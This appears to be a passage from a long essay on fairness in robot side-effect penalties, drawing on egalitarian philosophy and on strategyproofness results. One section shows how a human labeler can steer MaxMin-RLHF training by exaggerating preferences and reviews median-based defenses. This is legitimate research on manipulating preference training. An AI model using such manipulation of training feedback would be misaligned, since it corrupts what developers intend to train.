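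Harsanyi thought this reply inept. Anyone can enlarge his examples, for instance by asking whether a whole health service should give priority to the patients who would benefit most or to the most hopelessly ill. He also asked how many people it takes to turn a small case into a large one, if the two fall under different principles. That is a good answer if the difference is only one of numbers, but Rawls was distinguishing the rules that shape people's lives from the decisions people make under those rules. A hospital can follow fair rules without asking at each bedside who is worst off. In 2021, the philosopher Quinn Hiroshi Gibson applied this approach to health care, arguing for a Rawlsian theory that puts fair allocation procedures first instead of directly setting who should get what.

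A robot choosing a corridor makes a micro decision, so a designer who puts maximin in its reward can't claim Rawls's support. A company that installs the same penalty in a million robots comes closer to setting up an institution. It would then have to say which social positions count, and the result depends on how it groups people. If the ten students along the corridor form one group, the group's average loss is lower on route A, and Dana's influence mostly disappears. If people with migraines form a group, she may be its only member in the building, in which case she still controls the penalty.

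Rawls also doubted that cases like Arrow's would arise. He assumed that society is close-knit, meaning that when the better-off do better, the worst-off do too. Arrow replied that counterexamples are easy to find, such as cutting both income tax for the rich and welfare payments for the poor. He added that if Rawls were right, maximin and the sum would lead to the same policies, and nobody would need to choose between them. The corridor is not close-knit, because the route that is better for the nine is worse for Dana, and capture only matters where interests conflict like this.

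Rawls's moral defense of giving the worst-off absolute priority rested on Kant's principle that people should treat one another as ends and not only as means. Harsanyi replied that refusing someone a resource to which he had no prior right does not use him as a means. Side effects differ because the robot takes away a quiet evening that Dana already had so that somebody else can eat. She therefore has a stronger complaint than the untreated patient, but the nine students on route B have the same kind of complaint as she does. So this argument supports giving harms more weight than missed benefits, but it does not show that only the largest harm should count.

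The most important reply for a penalty is that Rawls compared people's shares of primary goods rather than their satisfaction. Primary goods are the things people need whatever they want from life: liberty, opportunity, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. By this measure, two people with the same rights and income are equally well off, even if one of them is miserable. If the robot measured losses this way, it would record no loss for Dana when its trolley passed, because she would be as rich and free as before. She could not control the penalty however sensitive she was, but it would no longer protect her from the noise.

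### Urgency, resources and responsibility for tastes

Philosophers soon began to study the choice between satisfaction and other measures in its own right. In *Preference and urgency*, Scanlon (1975) starts from the premise that almost any theory of right and wrong needs a standard for comparing how an action affects different people. A subjective standard relies only on those people's preferences, while an objective one relies on something else, such as the kind of interest at stake.

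*On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) quotes and discusses Scanlon's best-known example, a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The monument matters to him at least as much as food does. Yet his claim on strangers for help with the monument is weaker and less urgent than a claim for help with food would be, even if both would require the same sacrifice from them.

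Under a standard of urgency, the robot would consider what kind of harm its bystanders suffer, not how much they mind it. Chloe's allergic reaction is urgent, but a disappointing dinner is not, even for the student who has taught herself to enjoy only saffron dishes. A student who scores a noisy evening at −500 would count the same as a neighbor who scores it at −5, so nobody could gain influence by having a larger scale. But the exaggerator lies about the kind of harm she faces, and under this standard she would gain much more by claiming a medical condition than by claiming a strong dislike. Scanlon also wrote that people do seem to use objective standards, but that their reasons for doing so look inconclusive and possibly circular.

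Ronald Dworkin's *What Is Equality?* (1981) raised a different objection to using satisfaction as the measure. As Cohen recounts, Dworkin described a man called Louis who needs ancient claret and plovers' eggs to reach an ordinary level of welfare because he deliberately cultivated a taste for them. If justice required equal welfare, society would have to give Louis more than other people. Dworkin found that unacceptable and proposed equalizing resources instead. He counted people's physical and mental powers among their resources, so someone with a disability can claim extra, but someone with expensive preferences cannot. He made an exception for cravings people wish they did not have, which he classed with disabilities.

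Rawls reached a similar result in 1982 by appealing to responsibility. He compared someone who is satisfied with milk, bread and beans with someone who is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. He argued that giving the second person more would treat people as "passive carriers of desires", when they have some part in forming their preferences. Cohen found this hard to reconcile with Rawls's view of effort. Rawls had rejected extra pay for extra effort because nobody can tell how much of a person's effort comes from luck in her abilities. People would therefore bear the full cost of tastes they are only partly responsible for, but get no reward for effort they are also partly responsible for.

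The student with the saffron is like Louis and the epicure. By Dworkin's and Rawls's standards, she bears the whole burden of her taste, and the robot may cook as usual. The Friday cake is a harder case because possessions are resources, and the robot does take one from the cake's owner when the steam ruins it. But the loss counts only as the price of a cake, however he feels about it, so leaving one on the counter would no longer stop the robot from cooking a valuable dinner.

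### Choice and luck

In 1989, Richard Arneson drew a narrower lesson from people like Louis. Louis has no claim because he chose his taste, but someone who did not choose hers might still have one. Arneson proposed equal opportunity for welfare, which, as Cohen explains it, gives people with low welfare a claim unless the shortfall reflects their own choices, such as losing a gamble or wasting opportunities.

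Cohen agreed about choice but thought that welfare and resources each leave something out. He imagined a man who cannot move his legs and whose arms work well but hurt badly after he uses them. If only welfare mattered, being as cheerful as Dickens's Tiny Tim would leave the man with no claim to a wheelchair. If only resources and abilities mattered, he would have no claim to a painkiller, since he can move his arms better than most people. Cohen thought an egalitarian should pay for both. He called his own standard equal access to advantage, where advantage includes resources and welfare. To decide whether someone has a claim, he asked whether the person could have avoided the disadvantage or could now overcome it.

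If noise hurts Dana without stopping her from doing anything, she resembles the man with the painful arms. On a strict reading, Dworkin's theory treats her pain as an expensive taste for quiet. By Cohen's standard, the pain counts because she did not choose it.

The Tiny Tim case raises the opposite problem. Suppose the robot parks its trolley on a wheelchair ramp, and the student who needs the ramp is so good-humored that he hardly minds. His value function shows only a small loss, so a worst-off penalty does little to protect him. A penalty that measures satisfaction can therefore let sensitive people control the result while leaving out the losses of resilient people.

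Cohen also disagreed with Dworkin about tastes that people didn't choose. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul loves photography, which he can't afford. Paul hates fishing and couldn't have helped it. By Dworkin's standard Paul has no complaint, because he can afford to fish as easily as Fred can. Cohen would subsidize Paul's photography. He pointed out that people who need heavy sweaters and a lot of heating to feel as warm as everyone else also have an expensive taste in Dworkin's sense. This is probably his most persuasive example, since few people would say that someone who feels the cold should have to pay for the extra warmth herself.

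In the dormitory case, the choice test separates Chloe from the saffron student, as Dworkin's theory does. It also applies directly to the Friday cake, because the owner could avoid the loss by putting the cake in a cupboard.

On Cohen's view, what a person could do now also matters. Someone who could not have avoided a disadvantage but could now overcome it can ask others to pay for overcoming it, but can't expect them to compensate her for it instead unless that would be cheaper. Suppose earplugs would reduce Dana's loss on route A from 8 points to 3. If the building supplies them, route A is worth 10 − 6 = 4 under the worst-off penalty and route B is still worth 2. The robot takes A, and the other nine students lose 1 point each instead of 4.

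### Tastes that people identify with

In a later essay, *Expensive Taste Rides Again* (2004), Cohen changed his mind about some chosen tastes. Knight explains the change with an example in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment* (2009). Steve and Harry each have £10. A hamburger costs £2 and gives Harry 10 units of welfare, so he can get 50 units. Steve gets 10 units from a steak and only 1 from a hamburger. A steak costs £10, so the best he can do is 10 units. Steve once had Harry's taste and deliberately cultivated a taste for steak, but a steak also cost £2 then, and he could not have foreseen the rise.

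On Cohen's revised view, Steve may be responsible for liking steak but not for that taste being expensive, and only responsibility for the expense would count against him. Dworkin calls this bad price luck, as opposed to the bad preference luck of having a costly taste in the first place.

The burden that a bystander's sensitivity imposes is whatever the robot and the other students must give up to respect it. A student who took up silent meditation before the building had a robot resembles Steve, because her habit became a burden only when the robot arrived. A student who took it up after the delivery schedule went on the notice board knew what others would have to give up. The noise may now hurt both students equally, and they differ only in when they started meditating.

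Cohen also came to think that people should not always have to bear the expense of tastes they knowingly chose. As Knight reports, he distinguished brute tastes, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, from judgmental tastes, which rest on a belief that the thing is valuable. He argued that it is unreasonable to expect people to avoid or abandon a taste they identify with, because that would alienate them from something deep in themselves. This could restore the saffron student's claim, if she believes that careful cooking in silence is a better way to live. It would not help the owner of the Friday cake, because Cohen made an exception for people who welcome the expense of their tastes, and the cake's purpose is to create expense for the robot.

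Dworkin had already objected that Cohen's earlier theory was equality of welfare under a different name. As Knight summarizes the argument, people cultivate a taste because of other tastes they did not cultivate, so if unchosen tastes qualify for compensation, all tastes do.

Knight reaches a similar conclusion about the later theory with a different argument. He looks for a taste that someone chose without relying on any value judgment, and he finds almost none. He imagines a man who makes his choices by rolling dice, lands on Diet Coke and comes to like it. Even this man acts on a judgment that living by dice is worthwhile, and he could have refused the drink only by going against that judgment. Nearly every taste is therefore either unchosen or based on some judgment, so it qualifies under the later theory.

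If Dworkin and Knight are right, Cohen's test excludes almost nobody, and whoever is hardest to please again sets the robot's penalty. Cohen's 1989 essay contains one possible answer to Dworkin. Cohen wrote that genuine choice comes in degrees, and that the more relevant information a person had when she chose, the less cause she has for complaint. Knight proposes treating a value judgment as a possible obstacle to full responsibility, not as an automatic excuse. Under either idea, the robot could count only part of a loss. If it counted half of the saffron student's loss, she would have to lose more than twice as much as anyone else to set the penalty.

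### An allergy, a religious rule and a childhood taste

For each of four students, the table shows whether the student's special sensitivity would count toward the penalty under each theory. The student in the third column grew up in a silent house and has never been able to bear noise.

| Theory | Chloe's allergy | Self-taught taste for saffron | Childhood taste for silence | Friday cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
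| Rawls: primary goods | Not directly | No | No | Only the price of a cake |
| Scanlon: urgency | Yes | Very little | Very little | Very little |
| Dworkin: resources | Yes | No | Only if she wishes she did not have it | Only the price of a cake |
| Arneson and Cohen in 1989: choice | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Cohen in 2004: identification | Yes | Yes, if she believes in its value | Yes | No |

The exaggerator has no column because these theories are about how much a real loss should count, and most of her loss is invented.

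The choice test needs some care even for Chloe's allergy, which seems the easiest case and which every measure here except primary goods takes into account. She did not choose the allergy, but she chooses to eat in a shared kitchen and could avoid most of the danger by staying out. If every avoidable exposure counted as her choice, the robot could stop protecting her as soon as she went in. The test therefore needs a limit on how much a person can be expected to give up to avoid being harmed.

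A religious rule is a harder case, because people often inherit their religion and yet do not regard it as bad luck. In a 1986 article that Cohen quotes, Scanlon called it "distinctly odd" to compensate someone for the guilt that her religion makes her feel. Cohen amended his principle in response, so that a disadvantage qualifies for compensation only if the person did not choose it and would choose not to suffer from it. The believer thinks she ought to feel guilty, so her guilt does not qualify. A poor believer's travel costs on a pilgrimage do qualify, since she would gladly make the same journey for less. But if a man's religion requires a monument precisely because it is expensive, the cost of the monument does not qualify.

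Suppose a student's religion requires pans that have never touched pork, and the robot fries bacon in hers. She would gladly follow the rule without losing the pans, so the loss counts. Suppose instead that she is fasting and the smell of dinner makes the fast harder. That hardship counts only if she does not regard it as part of the fast. The robot could not tell by watching her, because she would stay out of the kitchen and look unhappy either way.

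The wording of such a test can change whose suffering counts. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, notes that some arguments deny compensation for tastes people would have chosen, as well as for those they did choose. Consider a student born with perfect pitch, who suffers whenever the trolley squeaks but would never give up her hearing. She would have chosen the gift, so the hypothetical version of the test would deny her compensation. Under Cohen's amended principle her suffering counts, because she would happily keep her hearing and be rid of the squeak.

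The disagreement is sharpest over the childhood taste. Scanlon held that how a preference arose does not affect the strength of a person's claim to have it satisfied. He considered a kind of interest peripheral if people may or may not develop it, and thought such an interest has no urgent claim on others even when the person couldn't help developing it. Cohen answered with two people who have the same expensive interest and cannot now get rid of it. One decided to develop it, knowing the cost, and the other acquired it without realizing. Cohen thought that helping the first would be charity, while helping the second would be justice. He also gave religion as an example of an interest that many people lack but that still has an urgent claim on others.

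Under the worst-off penalty, this dispute can decide the robot's route. If the student from the silent house has the same losses as Dana, the robot goes through the common room when those losses count in full, but takes the corridor when they count as an ordinary student's would.

### What the robot would have to know

Urgency is fairly easy to apply because the robot can often detect what kind of harm it is about to do. Judging what someone chose requires knowing their history, which a value function leaves out, so two students with identical value functions may have entirely different claims.

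People find this hard to judge too. Cohen observed that a vast range of people are neither plainly negligent nor plainly unlucky, such as grumpy people, who may deserve pity more than blame. Critics feared that his theory would drag political philosophy into the problem of free will. He replied that it might, and that this was "just tough luck". The robot has to choose a route even if that problem remains unsolved.

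Suppose the robot treats Dana as fragile only to the extent that it believes her sensitivity is both real and unchosen, and otherwise as an ordinary student. It then switches to route B only if it is at least about 43% sure of both, the same threshold as when only her fragility was in doubt. If it is 70% sure that Dana's migraines are real and, if they are, 60% sure that she did nothing to bring them on, the probability of both is 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, so it takes the corridor. If Dana is in fact ill and blameless, she loses 8 points, even though the robot thought each of those facts more likely than not.

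Better information would help, but collecting it is intrusive. Critics of equal welfare say that it would require intolerable surveillance, and Cohen illustrates the objection with a caller from the "Ministry of Equality" who asks whether you are unusually happy today. A robot that asked students how they came to dislike noise would be similarly intrusive, and their answers would be unreliable. Once students know that only unchosen sensitivities count, anyone who wants a quiet corridor has a reason to say she has been sensitive to noise since childhood.

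## Theorems on misreporting when the worst-off person's report decides

A student who wants a quiet corridor can lie about where her sensitivity came from and how intense it is. Economists have studied lies about intensity since the 1970s, and several of their theorems apply to rules that favor whoever is worst off.

A rule is strategyproof if no one can get a result she truly prefers by misreporting her preferences, whatever those preferences are and whatever everyone else reports. Wojtowicz and colleagues use an equivalent description from earlier work by Barberà and Peleg. In effect, each person faces a menu that depends only on other people's reports, and the rule gives her the item that her own report ranks highest.

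The worst-off penalty is not strategyproof. Suppose Dana moves out and Fay, who is a quarter as sensitive, takes her room. Fay loses 2 points when the robot uses the bedroom corridor (route A) and 0.75 when it goes through the common room (route B). If she reports these losses truthfully, the robot takes route A. If she claims Dana's losses of 8 and 3, it takes route B, so she loses 1.25 fewer points and the other nine students lose 27 more in total. If she claims twice Dana's losses, the robot stays in the kitchen and she loses nothing.

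Every bystander in the building has the same incentive to misreport, because they all lose least when the robot does nothing. A penalty based on the sum isn't strategyproof either, but Fay would have to claim more than 21 times Dana's losses to stop the robot.

### Two people on a line

The simplest theorems concern the choice of a single location. Two students live at the 0-meter and 10-meter marks of a long corridor, and each wants a robot to leave their shared vacuum cleaner close by. If the robot minimizes the larger of the two distances, it leaves the vacuum cleaner at 5. If the second student claims to live at 20, the robot leaves it at 10, where she actually lives, and the first student has to walk 10 meters instead of 5.

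In Alamdari and colleagues' doll experiment, the agent had the same objective under the worst-case score, but the other agents could not lie about their locations.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2009), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, worked out how close a strategyproof rule can come to the best result. One such rule leaves the vacuum cleaner at the leftmost position anyone reports. The student at 10 can't pull it toward her, and the student at 0 doesn't want to move it. The larger of their distances from it is then 10 meters, twice the minimum of 5.

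No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee better than twice the minimum. Suppose one did. With reports of 0 and 10, it would have to leave the vacuum cleaner strictly between them, say at 6. Suppose the second student actually lives at 6. If she reports 6, the rule must choose a point strictly between 0 and 6 to keep its guarantee. If she reports 10 instead, the vacuum cleaner ends up at 6, where she wants it, so the rule is not strategyproof.

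Choosing the location at random helps a little. Procaccia and Tennenholtz's best rule picks the leftmost report with probability 1/4, the rightmost with probability 1/4 and the midpoint with probability 1/2. For honest reports of 0 and 10, the larger of the two students' distances averages 7.5 meters, or 1.5 times the minimum, and they prove that no strategyproof rule can guarantee a lower ratio. The student at 10 expects to walk 5 meters. If she claims to live at 20, the midpoint moves to her home, but the rightmost report is now 10 meters past it. These effects cancel, so she still expects to walk 5 meters.

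If the designer wants to minimize the total distance instead, choosing the median report is optimal on a line and also strategyproof. With students at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, the median is 2, and it stays at 2 if the student at 10 claims to live at 100. However, she has to walk 8 meters, while a robot that minimized the largest distance would be only 5 meters from her if everyone reported truthfully.

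A factor of 2 is fairly small, but the model on a line leaves out fragility. Everyone's loss is a distance in meters, so nobody can claim that a meter hurts her ten times as much as it hurts her neighbor.

### Training a language model for its least satisfied group

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers compare pairs of answers from a language model. Ordinarily, the developer pools their choices to estimate a single reward function, then trains the model to score well on it. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proposed in *MaxMin-RLHF* to estimate a separate reward function for each group of people with similar preferences, then train the model to maximize the reward of whichever group gets the least. In their own tests, this served minority groups better than pooling did.

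MaxMin-RLHF is the closest that machine learning has come to a worst-off penalty based on people's reports. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is not strategyproof, using a counterexample with two labelers and two possible answers. The numbers below are from the paper, but the names of the answers and qualities are invented. A cautious answer scores 1/2 for directness and 1/2 for caution. A blunt answer scores 3/4 for directness and 0 for caution. The first labeler cares only about directness, while the second gives each quality a weight of 1/2.

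| | Cautious answer | Blunt answer |
|---|---|---|
| First labeler, true value | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Second labeler, true value | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Lowest value if both are honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| First labeler, claimed value | 0 | 3/4 |
| Lowest value after the false claim | 0 | 3/8 |

If both labelers are honest, the model learns to give the cautious answer. If the first labeler instead pretends to dislike caution as much as she likes directness, the cautious answer seems worth nothing to her, so the model learns to give the blunt one. Her true return rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other labeler's falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

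The lie works the same way as Dana's control over the robot's route. The first labeler makes herself the worst-off person under the answer she wants to avoid, and it doesn't matter that the second labeler sets the minimum under the other answer. She doesn't need a large lie, since claiming a dislike for caution just over a quarter as strong as her liking for directness would have been enough.

The example assumes that the model always gives the same answer. If it can alternate, the maximin policy after the false claim gives the blunt answer four times in seven. The first labeler then gets about 0.64 and the second about 0.43, so the lie still benefits the liar, but less.

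### What honesty costs in general

Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove two stronger results, and it would be easy to quote them against maximin. Both are about average welfare.

The first concerns Pessimistic Social Welfare, a method that maximizes the average of the labelers' estimated rewards while allowing for errors in the estimates. In the example, all labelers but one value the first of two answers, and the last labeler benefits slightly from the second. She makes the model choose the second answer by pretending to care intensely about a feature of it that nobody cares about. She gains only that slight benefit, while the group loses nearly all the welfare it could have had. A worst-off rule would have ranked the two answers equally even if she had reported honestly, because each is worth nothing to at least one labeler.

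The second result is that, with k labelers, every strategyproof method in some cases achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, however much data it has. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. By this theorem, if people may have any preferences and a rule without randomness can produce at least three outcomes, the rule is strategyproof only if one fixed person always gets her favorite outcome.

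Suppose one of ten labelers is this dictator. Her favorite answer is worth 1 to her and 0 to the other nine, while another answer is worth nearly 1 to all ten. The rule picks her favorite, so average welfare is 0.1 instead of nearly 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues state no bound for maximin, but in this example the worst-off labelers get 0 instead of nearly 1. Replacing maximin with the average would therefore not remove the conflict with honesty.

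Choosing the dictator by lottery is also strategyproof. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that it can also lose almost all the achievable welfare. They find that this happens when one person or a small group cares very strongly about something and a large majority leans slightly the other way. Dana's corridor is such a case, so the lottery does worst where a designer would most want a worst-off penalty.

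Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this pattern generally did not arise in four sets of human choices, which concerned kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The lottery lost only a limited share of welfare in those data. But the participants were judging hypothetical cases or comparing texts, and the results could easily be different in a building with one migraine sufferer.

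### A remedy based on the median

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that takes the median of people's preferences instead of the average. It has three steps:

- From each labeler's choices, estimate how much weight she gives to each feature, with a margin of error.
- For each feature separately, take the median weight across labelers.
- Choose the policy that does best under the least favorable medians the margins of error allow.

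Suppose five labelers give caution the weights −10, −1, 1, 2 and 3. The average is −1, so a model trained on it would avoid caution, while a model trained on the median, which is 1, would be as cautious as possible. The labeler at −10 can't change the median by claiming −1,000, and the labeler at 3, who already gets what she wants, gains nothing by claiming 300. Only the sign of the median affects the policy, and an honest report already pushes that sign in the direction the labeler wants.

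The method is only approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors mean that labelers can still gain something by lying. With d features and n comparisons from each labeler, the most that anyone can gain shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons halve it. With k labelers, the shortfall in average welfare is roughly √(d/k) + k·√(d/n), leaving out constants and a factor for how well the data cover the possible policies. Adding labelers makes the median a better approximation of the average, but each labeler then has to answer many more comparisons to keep the second term small.

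These guarantees assume that everyone's reward is a weighted sum of known features. They also assume that each labeler's comparisons cover every policy a lie might bring about, whereas the usual guarantees require data only on the best policy. Finally, people's weights must be distributed so that the median approaches the average as the group grows.

The most important assumption here is that the policy can set each feature independently. The labeler in the MaxMin-RLHF example gained by lying about caution because the model could get more directness only by giving up caution. The dormitory robot faces the same kind of tradeoff, since it can't deliver dinner without disturbing either the corridor or the common room. If it could set every feature independently, it would deliver dinner in silence, and there would be no side effect to penalize. The assumption therefore removes the conflict that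 a side-effect penalty has to handle.

A robot that used the median loss would also ignore people who are truly fragile. The median student loses 1 point on route A and 4 on route B, so the robot would take the corridor whether Dana loses 8 points or 800.

### Objections and rankings instead of intensities

A designer could keep people from exaggerating how strongly they object by asking only which options they object to. *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores* (Elkind, Neoh and Teh, 2025) studies this approach for projects such as festivals, which benefit a district but bother the people nearby. Residents state which projects they object to in each period, and a resident's loss is the number of times the district chooses a project she objects to. Minimizing the largest loss is not strategyproof even for individuals, whereas minimizing the total loss can be, though groups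 can still gain by lying together.

A small version of their counterexample has three neighbors and two months, with three possible events each month. In the first month, everybody objects to two of the events and nobody objects to the third, so the third goes ahead. In the second month, each event would bother a different neighbor. Suppose the rule picks the one that bothers Bea. If she also falsely objects to the first month's event, that choice would appear to give her two bad months. To keep the largest loss at 1, the rule has to pick a second-month event that bothers somebody else.

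Elkind and colleagues write that people gain by appearing "worse off". Each answer is only a yes or a no, but the rule adds up the answers over time, and a high enough total works like a high intensity. Elkind and colleagues also show that finding a profitable lie can be computationally very hard in general, but this would not stop Bea because her problem covers only two months.

A dormitory robot makes deliveries every evening, so a penalty that tracks each student's accumulated disturbance would be open to the same trick.

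Rankings carry slightly more information than yes-or-no answers. Armstrong and Mattei (2026), in *Optimal Voting*, looked for the voting rule that produces the highest expected welfare when voters submit only rankings. They studied positional rules, which give an option points according to its place on each ballot. For egalitarian welfare, meaning the utility of the least happy voter, the best positional rule as the number of voters grows is veto, which gives an option one point for every ballot that doesn't rank it last.

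Despite the rule's name, no single voter can veto an option. Suppose 100 people rank three options, which receive 20, 35 and 45 last places. The first option wins, although 20 people like it least, and one more last place would lower its score by only one point. The best rule of this kind for the worst-off person therefore gives each individual very little power, whereas a worst-off penalty can give one individual all the power.

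The two differ because they use different information. Armstrong and Mattei assume that all voters draw their utilities independently from the same distribution, and a ballot doesn't show how strongly a voter feels. The number of last places an option gets is then the best available clue to how bad its worst result will be. For the ten students, this means nobody knows in advance that Dana has migraines. If the students ranked the two routes, route A would get one last place and route B nine, so the robot would take the corridor.

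Veto achieves nearly all of the possible improvement over a random choice, but that improvement shrinks toward zero as the number of voters grows. In a large enough crowd, every option has at least one voter who strongly dislikes it, so the expected utility of the least happy voter is almost the same whichever option wins.

Veto isn't strategyproof, since a voter can rank a strong rival last instead of the option she likes least. Armstrong and Mattei note that positional rules become strategyproof if an option's points set its chance of winning rather than deciding the winner outright. The best of these randomized rules follows the first choice of a randomly drawn voter, even when the goal is egalitarian welfare. In their simulations with 100 voters and 20 options, the randomized rules produced much smaller gains than the deterministic ones under every distribution they tried.

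### Payments

Payments can give people a reason to report honestly. For example, if the highest bidder in an auction pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can do better than to bid what the item is worth to her.

In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Nisan and Ronen (1999) asked whether payments could do the same for a min-max goal. A set of tasks has to run on n machines. Each machine's owner knows how long it would take to run each task, and the designer wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. One strategyproof method auctions each task separately. The task goes to the machine with the shortest reported time, and that machine's owner receives a payment based on the second-shortest.

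Suppose there are ten machines and ten tasks. The first machine needs 60 minutes for any task, and the others need 61. The auctions give all ten tasks to the first machine, which finishes after 10 hours. Giving each machine one task would have taken 61 minutes.

In general, with n participants, this method can take up to n times as long as the best schedule. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee anything better, and Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved it in *A Proof of the Nisan-Ronen Conjecture* (2023). Ensuring honest reports at most doubled the largest loss on the line, but here the factor grows with the number of participants, even though the designer can pay them.

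The theorem depends on each owner having a separate private time for every task. If the only private fact about a machine is its overall speed, payments can make the best schedule strategyproof, as Archer and Tardos showed in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents* (2001). Whether payments could prevent misreporting under the worst-off penalty likewise depends on whether each bystander has one private value or several.

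Suppose the tenth student's losses on routes A and B are always in the ratio 8 to 3, so that only her k is private, and one point is worth one dollar to her. The building charges her nothing if the robot takes route A, $2.50 if her report moves it to route B, and $7.50 if her report keeps it in the kitchen. She then prefers A if her k is below 0.5, B if it is between 0.5 and 5/3, and the kitchen if it is higher. The robot's choice under the penalty switches at the same values of k, so she can't gain by lying. If charging someone for her migraines seems unfair, the building could instead pay her $7.50 when the robot takes A and $5 when it takes B.

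No such prices exist if the student can report her two losses separately. Suppose Gina would lose 4.5 points on route A and 3.9 on route B, while Hal would lose 3.9 on A and nothing on B. With Gina as the tenth student, A is worth 1 and B is worth 2, so the robot takes B. With Hal instead, A is worth 2.2 and B is still worth 2, so it takes A. Hal would lose 3.9 fewer points on B than on A, so the extra charge for B has to be at least $3.90 to stop him from copying Gina's report. But Gina would lose only 0.6 fewer points on B, so at that price she would rather copy Hal's report.

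The robot therefore reroutes for the student who benefits less, and no price can get both students to report honestly. This happens because the maximum depends on the size of the loss on each route, not on how much a student would save if the route changed.

In other settings, requiring both fairness and honest reporting leads to nothing happening. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (Kurashita and Sakai, 2026) studies the sale of identical items, such as public housing units, to people who each want one. Its fairness standard is egalitarian-equivalence rather than maximin. Under this standard, there must be a bundle of goods and money, the same bundle for everyone, that each person would find exactly as satisfying as her own result.

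The rules must also ensure that nobody loses by taking part and that nobody receives money. With three items and ten people, every strategyproof rule that meets these conditions allocates nothing unless the seven lowest valuations are all equal. This inaction resembles a frozen robot, although it comes from a different idea of equality. A weaker incentive condition, which rules out only obvious manipulations, allows efficient rules, but this depends on delicate circumstances.

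### Honest rules that favor the worst-off

Some maximin rules give people no incentive to misreport. In *Random Matching under Dichotomous Preferences*, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2004) considered people who care only whether their match is acceptable. The rule they studied chooses a lottery over matches by applying leximin to people's chances of an acceptable match, and they proved that it is strategyproof.

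Suppose the kitchen has one morning slot and one evening slot. Ana and Ben can use only the evening, and Chloe can use either. Leximin gives Chloe the morning for certain and gives Ana and Ben a 1/2 chance each of the evening. If Chloe claims she can use only the evening, each of the three has a 1/3 chance of it, so she loses a slot she was sure of by making herself seem harder to satisfy. If Ana claims to be flexible, Ben's chance of the evening rises to 2/3 and her own falls to at most 1/3.

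In *Leximin Allocations in the Real World*, Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah (2015) applied the idea to a California school district that had to offer unused classrooms to charter schools. Each school found only some buildings acceptable. Leximin lotteries are strategyproof in this setting, even against groups of schools that coordinate their reports.

Dominant resource fairness, a rule for dividing a computer cluster, works without yes-or-no preferences. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011), which introduced the rule, gives the example of a cluster with 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of the first user's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of the second user's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. A user's dominant resource is the one her tasks use the largest share of. For the first user that is memory, at 2/9 of the total per task, and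 for the second it is processors, at 1/3. The rule makes the smallest share any user has of her dominant resource as large as possible, so the first user runs three tasks, the second runs two, and each has 2/3 of her dominant resource.

If the first user claims to need 6 gigabytes per task, each of her tasks seems to take 1/3 of the memory. This makes her look better supplied than she is, so the rule gives her enough for 2.25 tasks, fewer than if she had reported her true needs.

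Under all these rules, nobody gets priority by saying that she cares more. An acceptable slot counts the same for a desperate student as for a relaxed one, and the cluster's rule compares users' shares of equipment rather than their satisfaction, much as Rawls and Dworkin wanted to compare people. A false claim of need also tends to hurt the person who makes it, because she gives up something she could have used or receives something she can't use.

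That second feature is harder to find in a side-effect penalty. Classrooms and processors go to particular users, but a quiet corridor is quiet for everybody. When Fay exaggerates, she gives up nothing she wanted from the robot. Bea likewise lost nothing by falsely objecting to the first event, which is why yes-or-no answers prevented misreporting in the classroom lottery but not in the festival schedule.

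The classroom theorem also assumes that people's *preferences* are yes-or-no, and a form with two boxes doesn't make them so. Suppose the robot asks each student only whether the trolley harms her. A student who finds it mildly annoying has a reason to tick "yes", and the theorem doesn't rule this out.

### Acting as if fragile

A robot may never ask for a report. Alamdari and colleagues list watching the environment as one way to learn other people's values, and a robot that learns this way treats behavior as the report. To misreport to such a robot, a bystander has to act as if she were fragile.

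The labelers in Kleine Buening and colleagues' model already lie in roughly this way. Instead of stating false weights, they choose between pairs of answers as someone with different weights would, and the method infers the wrong weights. But the designer decides which pairs they see, so they can't influence how well the data cover the possible policies. A student in a corridor decides when to be in her room, which door to close and what the robot sees her do, so the approximate guarantee for the median method doesn't extend to her.

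Suppose the robot assumes each student is either ordinary or as fragile as Dana, and starts with a 1% chance that Fay is fragile. When the trolley comes, the robot expects an ordinary student to leave her room on one evening in ten and a fragile student on eight in ten. Each time Fay walks out, the odds that she is fragile rise eightfold. The probability rises to about 7% after one evening, 39% after two and 84% after three. If the robot knows that everyone else is ordinary, it switches to route B once that probability reaches 43%, so three evenings are enough.

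From then on the robot avoids the corridor, so it no longer sees how she reacts there. It would have to go back occasionally to discover its mistake, and each visit would risk 8 points of harm if she really is fragile.

Acting is a greater burden than lying on a form. If Fay loses 2 points for each evening out, she loses 6 points to save 1.25 per delivery, and she is ahead after the fifth delivery. This burden discourages people who would gain little from acting, as long as they don't expect the robot to stay for long. It also falls on people who are truly fragile, if they have to keep showing that they are.

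People do fake their behavior to influence algorithms. Ghodsi and colleagues report that a large search company gave dedicated machines to users who could guarantee high utilization, and that some users added infinite loops to their code to keep the machines busy.

The loops used real processor time, and Fay really does spend her evenings elsewhere. If she also gave up the headphones that had made the noise bearable, her losses would become real too, and she could report them honestly. Strategyproofness would not prevent this, because it rules out only gains from false reports.

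## Vulnerability that is real but created on purpose

Fay without her headphones and the owner of the Friday cake both chose their losses, but the losses are real, so checking their honesty would not help the robot.

### A loss that never happens

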